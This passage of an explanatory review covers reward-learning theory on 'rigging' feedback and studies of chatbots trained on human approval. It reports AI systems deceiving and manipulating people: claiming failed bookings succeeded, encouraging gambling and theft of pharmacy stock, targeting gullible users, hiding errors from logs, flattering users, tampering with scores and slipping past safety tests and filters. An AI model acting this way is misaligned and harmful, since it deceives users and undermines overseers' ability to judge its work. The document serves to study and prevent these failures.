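No such rule exists for the independent parents. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of R_banker, so η must assign R_banker with certainty to every environment where she would say that, including this one. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of R_doctor, so η must also assign R_doctor with certainty to this environment, but it can't do both.

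Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best policy. But the counterpart's correct reward can include terms that nobody asked for. For the independent parents, when both would answer "banker", the correct reward is 1.5 · R_banker − 0.5 · R_doctor, which penalizes being a doctor although neither parent asked for that.

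### Needless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also built the example as a small grid. From the program's starting square, money is one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Collecting the money adds 10 under the banker's reward function, collecting the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor's, and every step subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the program visits determines which function applies. If it visits neither, each function has a weight of one half.

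In one version, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". Going straight to the money would score 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 under the banker's function. But the learning process counts only answers the program has received, so without visiting a parent, the program scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It therefore learned to go to the mother, get the answer it could already predict, and go back to the money, which takes five steps and scores 9.5.

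In another version, both parents always say "doctor". Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, but the program learned to take the money without asking anyone, which scores a nominal 4.9. It earned only −0.1 by the doctor's function, which either parent would have confirmed. Fetching the stethoscope straight away would have earned 0.9.

If both parents would say "doctor", a child who has to ask one of them cannot rig the answer by choosing which one to ask. The process became riggable because the program could avoid asking. Any rule that treats a missing answer as partial permission is riggable for the same reason.

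These results come from a tiny grid and a program that searches for the highest score by its own calculation. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that systems trained with common reinforcement learning algorithms need not end up choosing actions for the sake of reward. But a policy can learn to steer answers without aiming to, because training reinforces any habit that happens to bring more lenient answers, just as it reinforces useful habits. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in trained language models.

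### Losing by every standard

The program that walked to the mother did worse than it could have under both reward functions. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 instead of 9.5 under the banker reward function, and −0.1 instead of −0.5 under the doctor reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, meaning that another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the process could select.

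Rohin Shah gives an everyday example in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020). A student called Sandra should start her project today, whatever the deadline is. Instead, she spends today getting her teacher to set a later deadline. Under any fixed deadline, she would have wasted a day, but she comes out ahead because the deadline moved.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that every riggable process could lead to such a sacrifice if its reward functions had different values. To show this, they take two actions, a and b, that lead to different average reward functions, and replace the rewards with these:

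| | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1, which the system learns after a | 1 | 2 |
| Reward function 2, which the system learns after b | −1 | 0 |

Action b scores 1 more than action a under both functions. But taking a leaves the system with function 1 and a score of 1, while taking b leaves it with function 2 and a score of 0, so the system takes a.

The theorem allows for riggable systems that waste no reward. The child who knows what each parent will say can rig the process without losing any reward, because asking the mother is as easy as asking the father. If asking her carried a penalty of 1, the child would still do it, for a reward of 9 instead of 1, and would then be sacrificing reward with certainty. A designer who tests a riggable system and sees nothing wrong may have chosen rewards for which rigging sacrifices little or nothing.

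### Unriggable processes can still go wrong

Unriggability constrains only the average outcome, so a system may still be able to change which reward function goes with which situation. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because it then earns its reward when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

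Rohin Shah notes that Sandra could do something similar by getting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. The mix of deadlines would stay the same, but she would have manipulated every one.

Uninfluenceability rules out the chess swap, but it doesn't ensure the system learns the right thing. In *Reward function learning* (2018), an earlier post on the same theory, Armstrong imagines a household robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash up. The rule "ask the adult" is uninfluenceable, but so are "ask the infant", "ask the adult and do the opposite" and "never learn anything".

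A reader's comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), which introduces the paper, adds a harsher case in which the reward function is permanently fixed and counts how often the human teacher smiles. The process is unriggable because the system can't change this function, yet the system still gains by giving the teacher a drug that makes her smile. Preventing the system from influencing the choice of reward function therefore doesn't protect the teacher if her reactions are part of the reward.

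### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the reward depend on what would have happened without the system's interference. In their example, a system told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence what was written. If the instruction refers to the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the system can write the reward itself. If it refers to the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the system on, the system gains nothing by writing one, because its note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

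In general, the designer chooses a default policy, π₀, and gives each environment the reward functions that the original process would have selected if the system had followed π₀ there:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The result depends only on the environment and the default policy, so it is uninfluenceable whatever the original process was. On the grid, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the correct reward function was the one she would name. The table compares the original program with the counterfactual one.

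| Parents' answers | Original program, by its own accounting | Original program, true reward | Counterfactual program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When all four combinations were equally likely, the original program asked the father because he was two steps closer. But the parents disagreed half the time, and when they did, the program collected the wrong object. The counterfactual program made the longer trip to the mother. It earned more true reward partly because the researchers defined true reward by the mother's answer, the same standard the program used.

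The remedy also requires the system to predict what a person would have said in circumstances that never arose. This is easy on the grid, because the program has the probability of each answer. A delivery robot would need a good model of its owner. She may also have no opinion on whether a robot may cross a neighbour's drive, for example, until the robot's arrival makes her consider it. Armstrong suggests in the 2018 post that the default could be a "pure learning agent", which learns without trying to maximise anything, and says that the challenge is to define it.

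Armstrong and colleagues concede that any learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a designer who wants to avoid rigging has to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But people need to be able to correct a reward model when the policy finds behaviour that nobody foresaw, which was the reason for continuing to ask questions during training. In 2018, Armstrong was willing to accept a little rigging in exchange for other advantages, and proposed research on measuring and limiting it.

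### Whom to ask, when and about what

The theory suggests testing any way of collecting feedback by asking whether the system can make a particular answer more likely through its own choices. The grid shows the danger of letting the system choose whom to ask. A chatbot that could send its replies to either a strict or a lenient annotator would gain by picking the lenient one. Assigning annotators at random removes that choice.

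Removing the choice may make the answers less informative. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. A system wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and death is easier to provide. If it must immediately ask a guard chosen at random and accept the answer, it can't rig the outcome, but it will be wrong half the time. Working out which guard is truthful and then asking only him seems better, but the system can rig that process by continually putting off the question or by pressuring the truthful guard into saying "death" before his answer counts. The post's solution is again counterfactual, using the answer the truthful guard would have given if the system had asked him at the start.

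A person's threshold for labeling behavior acceptable can shift with what she is used to, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment. A delivery robot whose labels count only from next month could therefore gain by behaving badly until then, so that its owner expects less. Comparisons are less open to this manipulation, since the owner judges each delivery against another one rather than against what she has come to expect.

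But comparisons depend on which alternatives the person sees. Rohin Shah describes a robot that infers Alice's taste from what she eats. Apples are easier for it to grip than bananas, so it throws the bananas away. Alice then eats an apple, and the robot "infers" that she likes apples. Alice's preference was never ambiguous, but the robot's rule for interpreting her choice ignored that it had left her no alternative. Shah thinks this could happen in most of the reward-learning systems of 2020 if their optimisation were powerful enough. A policy that affects which behaviours people compare could likewise exploit the effect of pair selection that Pukdee and colleagues described.

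### Would a proper Bayesian ask leading questions?

Whether a system gains from a leading question depends on how it interprets the answer. Suppose the delivery robot's program assigns equal probability to the owner minding the flowerbed route and not minding it. If the robot asks neutrally, she gives the right answer 90% of the time. It could also ask, "You don't mind if I take the quick way, do you?" If she doesn't mind, she says so 95% of the time. If she does mind, she still says "I don't mind" 60% of the time out of politeness.

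A program that ignores how the question is worded treats any answer as 90% reliable. After the neutral question, its belief that she doesn't mind is still 50% on average. After the leading question, she says "I don't mind" 77.5% of the time, and the average belief rises to 72%. The program can therefore rig the outcome by choosing the wording.

A program that accounts for the question's wording raises its belief only to 61% if she says "I don't mind", and lowers it to 11% if she says she does mind. Its average belief after her answer is still exactly 50%. The leading question gives this program 0.14 bits of information and the neutral one gives it 0.53, so it has a reason to ask neutrally.

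In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, one reader used this kind of argument to claim that a system which asks the most informative questions would not be particularly manipulative. Armstrong objected that a series of questions might lead people to conclude that they want a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure. The system would rate such questions as very valuable, so it would look for them. The reader replied that a question has no value if the system can already predict how people will answer. Armstrong answered that this fails if the designers have programmed the answer to act as an endorsement. The system then needs to obtain the answer even when it has nothing to learn from it, as happened with the program that walked to the mother on the grid.

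The reader's argument works for a system that asks in order to learn, and Armstrong's objection applies to one that asks in order to get permission. The reader also admitted that his proposal offers no protection once a system is confident and badly wrong about what people want.

Rohin Shah made a related argument about *assistance games*, in which a person has a fixed reward function and a system tries to maximise it without knowing what it is. He thinks rigging arises when designers train the part of a system that acts but not the part that interprets evidence, so the acting part learns to mislead the interpreting part. In an assistance game, the best policy maximises expected reward under the system's initial beliefs, so it must respect conservation of expected evidence, and the system gains nothing by misleading itself.

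Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) that a Bayesian system can still behave as if it were rigging, because some reasonable reward functions depend on what a person says. For example, a medical system that may operate only with the patient's consent has a reason to talk her into consenting, even if it has nothing left to learn about her wishes.

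His other example is heroin. Most people refuse it if asked beforehand, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. A system that assumes people always know and express their true reward has to find a reward function that fits both facts, such as "heroin is bad if you ask first and good if you force it on the person first". The system would then force heroin on people, even though no part of it had tricked another. The mistake is in its answer model, which doesn't account for answers caused by the drug.

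Armstrong thinks forbidding every action that changes what people want would go too far. If someone dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries, most people would let a system mildly encourage her to try them. The system needs some way to distinguish encouragement from force, but what she says before and after is much the same in both cases. *New year, new research agenda post* makes the point about answer models in general. A system that assumes nobody can be manipulated will become extremely manipulative, because it will take high marks for a deception as evidence that people enjoy being deceived.

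One possible response is to use conservation of expected evidence as a warning sign. A commenter on *Uncertainty about one's utility function* asks whether a system could learn what counts as coercion this way. If the system detects that a certain way of asking would reliably produce a favorable answer, it should not treat that answer as evidence. This would help with the polite owner, but only if the system already expects her reward to stay fixed while her answers change.

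Much of the dispute turned out to be a misunderstanding. Rohin Shah said he had claimed only that the best policy for an assistance game would not rig the learning process relative to the system's own initial beliefs. He agreed that those beliefs could be wrong and that assistance games "don't even come close" to dealing with people who learn new preferences. Armstrong agreed that a system cannot rig the learning process if it is learning about something it cannot influence. But he added that many processes only look like this. For example, a system might start at 50–50 between cake and death and then believe whatever the programmer says. It is still unclear whether a person's preferences are fixed enough, and an answer model accurate enough, for the Bayesian guarantee to mean much.

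### Does the system have to be well motivated already?

A different proposal is to have the system ask people what they prefer, explain the options and their consequences, and ask how to phrase the question whenever the phrasing would change the answer. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* attributes this idea to Rohin Shah and argues that it is safe only if the system is already well motivated. A hostile system would follow the requirement literally while undermining its purpose. A system that cared only about getting feedback might fill the universe with imitation humans that give it endlessly.

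Ordinary questions are the harder part of the argument. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" normally wastes a person's time, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. To know when to ask, the robot has to know that people care about cats. It also has to know which influences people would object to in order to word its questions fairly. A designer could tell the system to ask how to phrase its questions once it is able to elicit any answer, but a very persuasive system would be able to do that from the start, so it would ask about phrasing for every six-centimetre move.

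In the comments, a critic replied that one person, Alice, can help another, Bob, in this way without knowing everything he values. The critic thought she could probably help an alien too, and that she would make mistakes but hardly catastrophic ones. The reply in defense of the post was that Alice understands Bob because both are human, and that with a sufficiently strange alien she would only project human assumptions onto what it says. The critic thought Alice could first learn how the alien's mind works and be very cautious until then. The two sides disagreed about whether such a mind might be impossible to learn from observation.

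The cat example shows that a system needs some knowledge of human values before it can ask good questions, but not that it must know nearly all of them. The post allows for a gradual route, in which other methods make a system well motivated enough to ask honestly, and the answers then improve both its values and its later questions. This is more plausible for a delivery robot, whose owner can notice a loaded question and ignore it, than for a system that can hypnotise a viewer through the colour scheme of an explanatory video. The post uses the video as an example of influence that looks perfectly normal.

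## Manipulation found in systems trained on human approval

A simulated robot hand at OpenAI won approval for appearing to grasp an object when it had not, because people could not easily judge depth in the clips. In 2017, OpenAI's researchers kept asking people the same question but added thick white lines to the scene, which let them see when the hand was empty.

A person who judges a program's work from a log can similarly miss errors. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, a program installs a driver and can add a command that discards error messages. If the log is empty afterwards, the person has to guess whether the program hid an error.

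Suppose a human evaluator scores a run −1 if it has an error and 1 if it doesn't, and she thinks 20% of empty logs hide an error. She then values an empty log at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so a program that has failed raises its score from −1 to 0.6 by hiding the failure. Hiding gains nothing only if she assumes that every empty log hides an error, but then she wrongly gives −1 to programs that had no errors to report.

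### False bookings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chatbot on users' thumbs up and thumbs down would teach it to manipulate them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and trained it further with repeated rounds of KTO, a method for learning from labels.

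In each round, the chatbot talked to another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The chatbot was then trained on these labels, and the new version started the next round.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
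|---|---|---|
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event; the booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, discourage the user from booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Therapy | Has a harmful habit, such as gambling, and wants encouragement | Encourage the habit and leave out the risks |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
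| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicine from her pharmacy and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had behaved well in most conversations and KTO could discover new behaviour only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The habits also spread between settings. A chatbot trained only on the advice conversations learned to make false claims about bookings.

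The advice setting comes closest to the riggable processes described in the previous section. A simulated user who tried the harmful activity had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore gained higher ratings by changing what the user did before she rated it.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with a gambling habit would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging the habit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting with two groups of users, and the chatbot could read notes about them. One group rated encouragement highly, and the notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other group rated sound advice highly, and the notes described them as independent.

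Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes about each user differed only in favourite colour, not gullibility, and the chatbot still learned to target the people who liked red. When the two groups started with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

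The way the researchers selected thumbs ratings may have increased this small group's influence. They counted only the top 6.25% of conversations as thumbs up, so if the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they would supply about a third of the good examples. Real thumbs ratings probably also come mostly from people with strong reactions, which could overrepresent a small group in the same way.

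A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it cannot identify the few who would fall for a particular trick and use it only on them. Williams and colleagues see this as an important advantage of annotators over users, though it disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves and reveal some of their views.

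### Safety tests that missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (flattery and undue agreement). Even chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. The test questions did not include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so they were unlikely to expose a chatbot that misbehaved only with certain users.

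The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. In the therapy setting this had little effect, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those scores would have thought the chatbot was safer.

The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of bad replies. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

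In the booking setting, the filter backfired. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let this through, although its instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. Among replies that pass a filter, the ones that most please a susceptible user are likely to be those closest to the limit, and training on them can push the chatbot's later replies past it.

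When the researchers had a trained chatbot reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. Quite often, the reasoning also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's benefit, but the reply did not mention this. The reasoning rarely showed openly harmful motives with no appeal to the user's well-being. The researchers had not trained the chatbot on written reasoning, and such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

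### How realistic are the simulated users?

A language model played every user, and the researchers' instructions affected which replies it rewarded. The experiments show what training does when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a booking tool would not always fail and harmful activities would not reliably lead to better ratings. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority of susceptible users is enough for a model to learn manipulation.

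This argument works best for the therapy setting, where it was tested. Manipulation in the booking setting doesn't depend on a special minority of users, since nobody can see the failed tool call and most people are pleased to hear that they have a ticket. But a real traveller would discover the problem by the time she got to the airport. If she could still change her rating then, the chatbot would lose more approval from the false claim than it had gained. The simulated conversations ended too early for this, as many real ones do when people rate a reply straight away.

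The experiments also provide little evidence about long-term manipulation. Most of the training covered one or two exchanges with each user. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase noticeably. They did not run tests with real users, because repeatedly releasing new versions would have been expensive and some of the settings could have harmed people.

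Users can also corrupt training on purpose by giving a thumbs up to replies they know are false or harmful. A company that trains AI systems on user feedback therefore has to account for dishonest ratings as well as mistaken ones.

### The GPT-4o update

Some months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, a product that 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

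OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data.

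Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weight of the thumbs reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
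| 20% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The order reverses once the thumbs reward makes up more than 30% of the total. A designer who tested it at 20% would see no problem, but a later change that weakened the main reward could push the thumbs reward's share above 30%.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had liked it, and later said this decision was wrong.

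The trial with users was not an independent check, because it measured thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things. A chatbot that had learned to win thumbs up by flattering people would also do well in such a trial by flattering them. OpenAI later added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a release, even when the trial figures look good.

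It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It did not report training the same update without that reward, which would have measured the reward's effect. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

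### More convincing but no more correct

A system can also mislead the people who evaluate it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with paid evaluators who had relevant experience and earned more for correct judgements. In one task, a language model answered a question about a long text by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the model's answer was right, and could consult the text. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

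The researchers compared each model's output before and after reinforcement learning. For the questions about texts, they trained with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of arguments for particular answers and one based on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only a few simple tests per program.

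| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Texts, comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the texts both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

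The trained model's arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing fabrications. In one case, it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it often failed the evaluator's first test.

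*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported problems in the code that change what these results mean. During training, the program shortened the texts so much that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the text. In those examples, the policy could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could only make the policy's arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

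They then reran the training with the comparison-based reward, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full texts. The programming task had a milder form of the problem, with roughly a third of the descriptions cut off, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

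The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the results. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing when it is wrong, and the original evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the original experiment is now better evidence about what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts than about reinforcement learning under normal conditions.

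In a control that fits this reading, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true correctness of their answers. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Chandna and colleagues doubt only that the experiment shows how often misleading behavior arises with paid annotators. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, or that user feedback has already caused such behavior in real products.

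### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

Training can teach chatbots to flatter, without any deception about facts, if people choose replies that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found flattery in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

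To see whether human comparisons encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then predicted people's choices with

P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is 1 if reply A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α measures how much that feature matters. The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful replies.

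Sharma and colleagues found that optimising replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of flattery and reduced others. When they added a request for truthful replies to the reward model's prompt, it selected more truthful ones, so without that request it had been scoring some less truthful replies higher for other qualities.

Sometimes the user is right, so a preference for agreement is not always a preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table covers three collections of comparisons. The difference is the share of pairs in which the more agreeable reply won, minus the share in which the less agreeable one won.

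| Dataset | Who compared the replies | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement is weak overall. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured it when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement. The groups had different instructions, questions and replies, so the table cannot show which difference mattered. The grading model matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of test items, but those judges were among the paper's researchers.

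Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play down those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

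Information about the user had a larger effect, even without further training. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments also depended on information about the user, but in that case the chatbot had learned from feedback how to use it.

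### Flattery before any comparisons

Many researchers have blamed human comparisons for flattery without checking whether the flattery was already there. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by measuring flattery in three small models, first after each had learned to imitate good replies and again after it had learned from comparisons. The models' developers had published the versions from each stage of training. In the table, higher numbers mean more flattery.

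| Model | Abandons a correct answer when challenged | Agrees with the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Learning from comparisons raised the flattery score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, but most of the flattery was present before this training. The largest later increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

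This is good evidence that comparisons were not the main source of flattery in these models, but it does not rule out that human approval contributed. Larger models that had learned from preferences wrote much of the text that the three models imitated, and could have passed on their flattery. In all three datasets of comparisons, the winning replies also activated an internal pattern associated with flattery more strongly than the losing ones. The models learned from published datasets, so the results do not cover a chatbot that keeps learning from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

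### The question, the person and what she can see

None of these experiments varies the type of question while keeping the people and their information the same. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users who could not see what lay behind a reply, so any fault in the ratings could come from the binary label, the users or what they could see. Williams and colleagues converted ratings from the same simulated users into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, but did not train a second chatbot on comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets all consist of comparisons, so the type of question cannot explain the differences between them.

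Wen and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of feedback. For questions about texts, they trained one reward model on judgements of individual arguments and another on comparisons. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points with both. But different people supplied the two sets of judgements, and neither reward model was given the text. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only whether each output was correct, and they suggest testing whether evaluators would be harder to mislead if they gave more detailed feedback.

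There is more direct evidence that what the judge can see matters. Adding white lines around the robot hand changed what people could see without changing the question they were asked, though this was a fix and not a controlled experiment. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, the reward always came from a model trained on comparisons, and restoring the full text raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. But the policy also got the full text back, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the judge could see either.

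Separating the factors would take an experiment in which the same people label and compare the same booking conversations, with and without the tool's error messages. Researchers could then train a chatbot on each of the four sets of answers and count each one's false bookings.

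## Collecting feedback that the system cannot steer

Suppose the delivery robot learns from scores that its owner enters in an app. It can raise its scores by delivering well, but also by interfering with the app, hiding early in a trip what it will do later, or promising to be more punctual than it can be. The counterfactual remedy from the theory would address all three problems, but the system would have to predict what people would have said without its influence. Researchers have tested simpler methods, each of which prevents only some of these problems.

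### Asking about an action the system did not take

In ordinary training, the system acts and then receives a score for that action. If the action corrupts the score, training reinforces the corruption. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate acting from asking. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the person about the other, k. The person's *approval* is a score for how good she expects k to be in the long run. The program then updates its policy with

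θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α sets the size of the change, and d is the score that reaches the program. The last term is the direction of change that makes k more likely in situation s. The action the program actually took does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the owner scores delivering as 1 and tampering with the app as 0, but tampering adds 10 to the score the app records at that step. The policy currently chooses each action half the time.

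| Action taken | Score if the question is about delivering | Score if the question is about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the question is always about the action the robot took, so delivering scores 1, tampering scores 10, and the robot learns to tamper. If the action asked about is instead drawn independently of the action taken, delivering scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5. Delivering leads by 1, as it would if nobody could tamper. Raising the bonus from tampering from 10 to 1,000 would give averages of 501 and 500, but the scores would vary so much that the program would need far more answers to detect the difference.

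The general proof uses the same cancellation. The bonus does not depend on k, and the average of ∇ log π(k | s) over the policy's own choices is zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The bonus therefore adds nothing to the average update.

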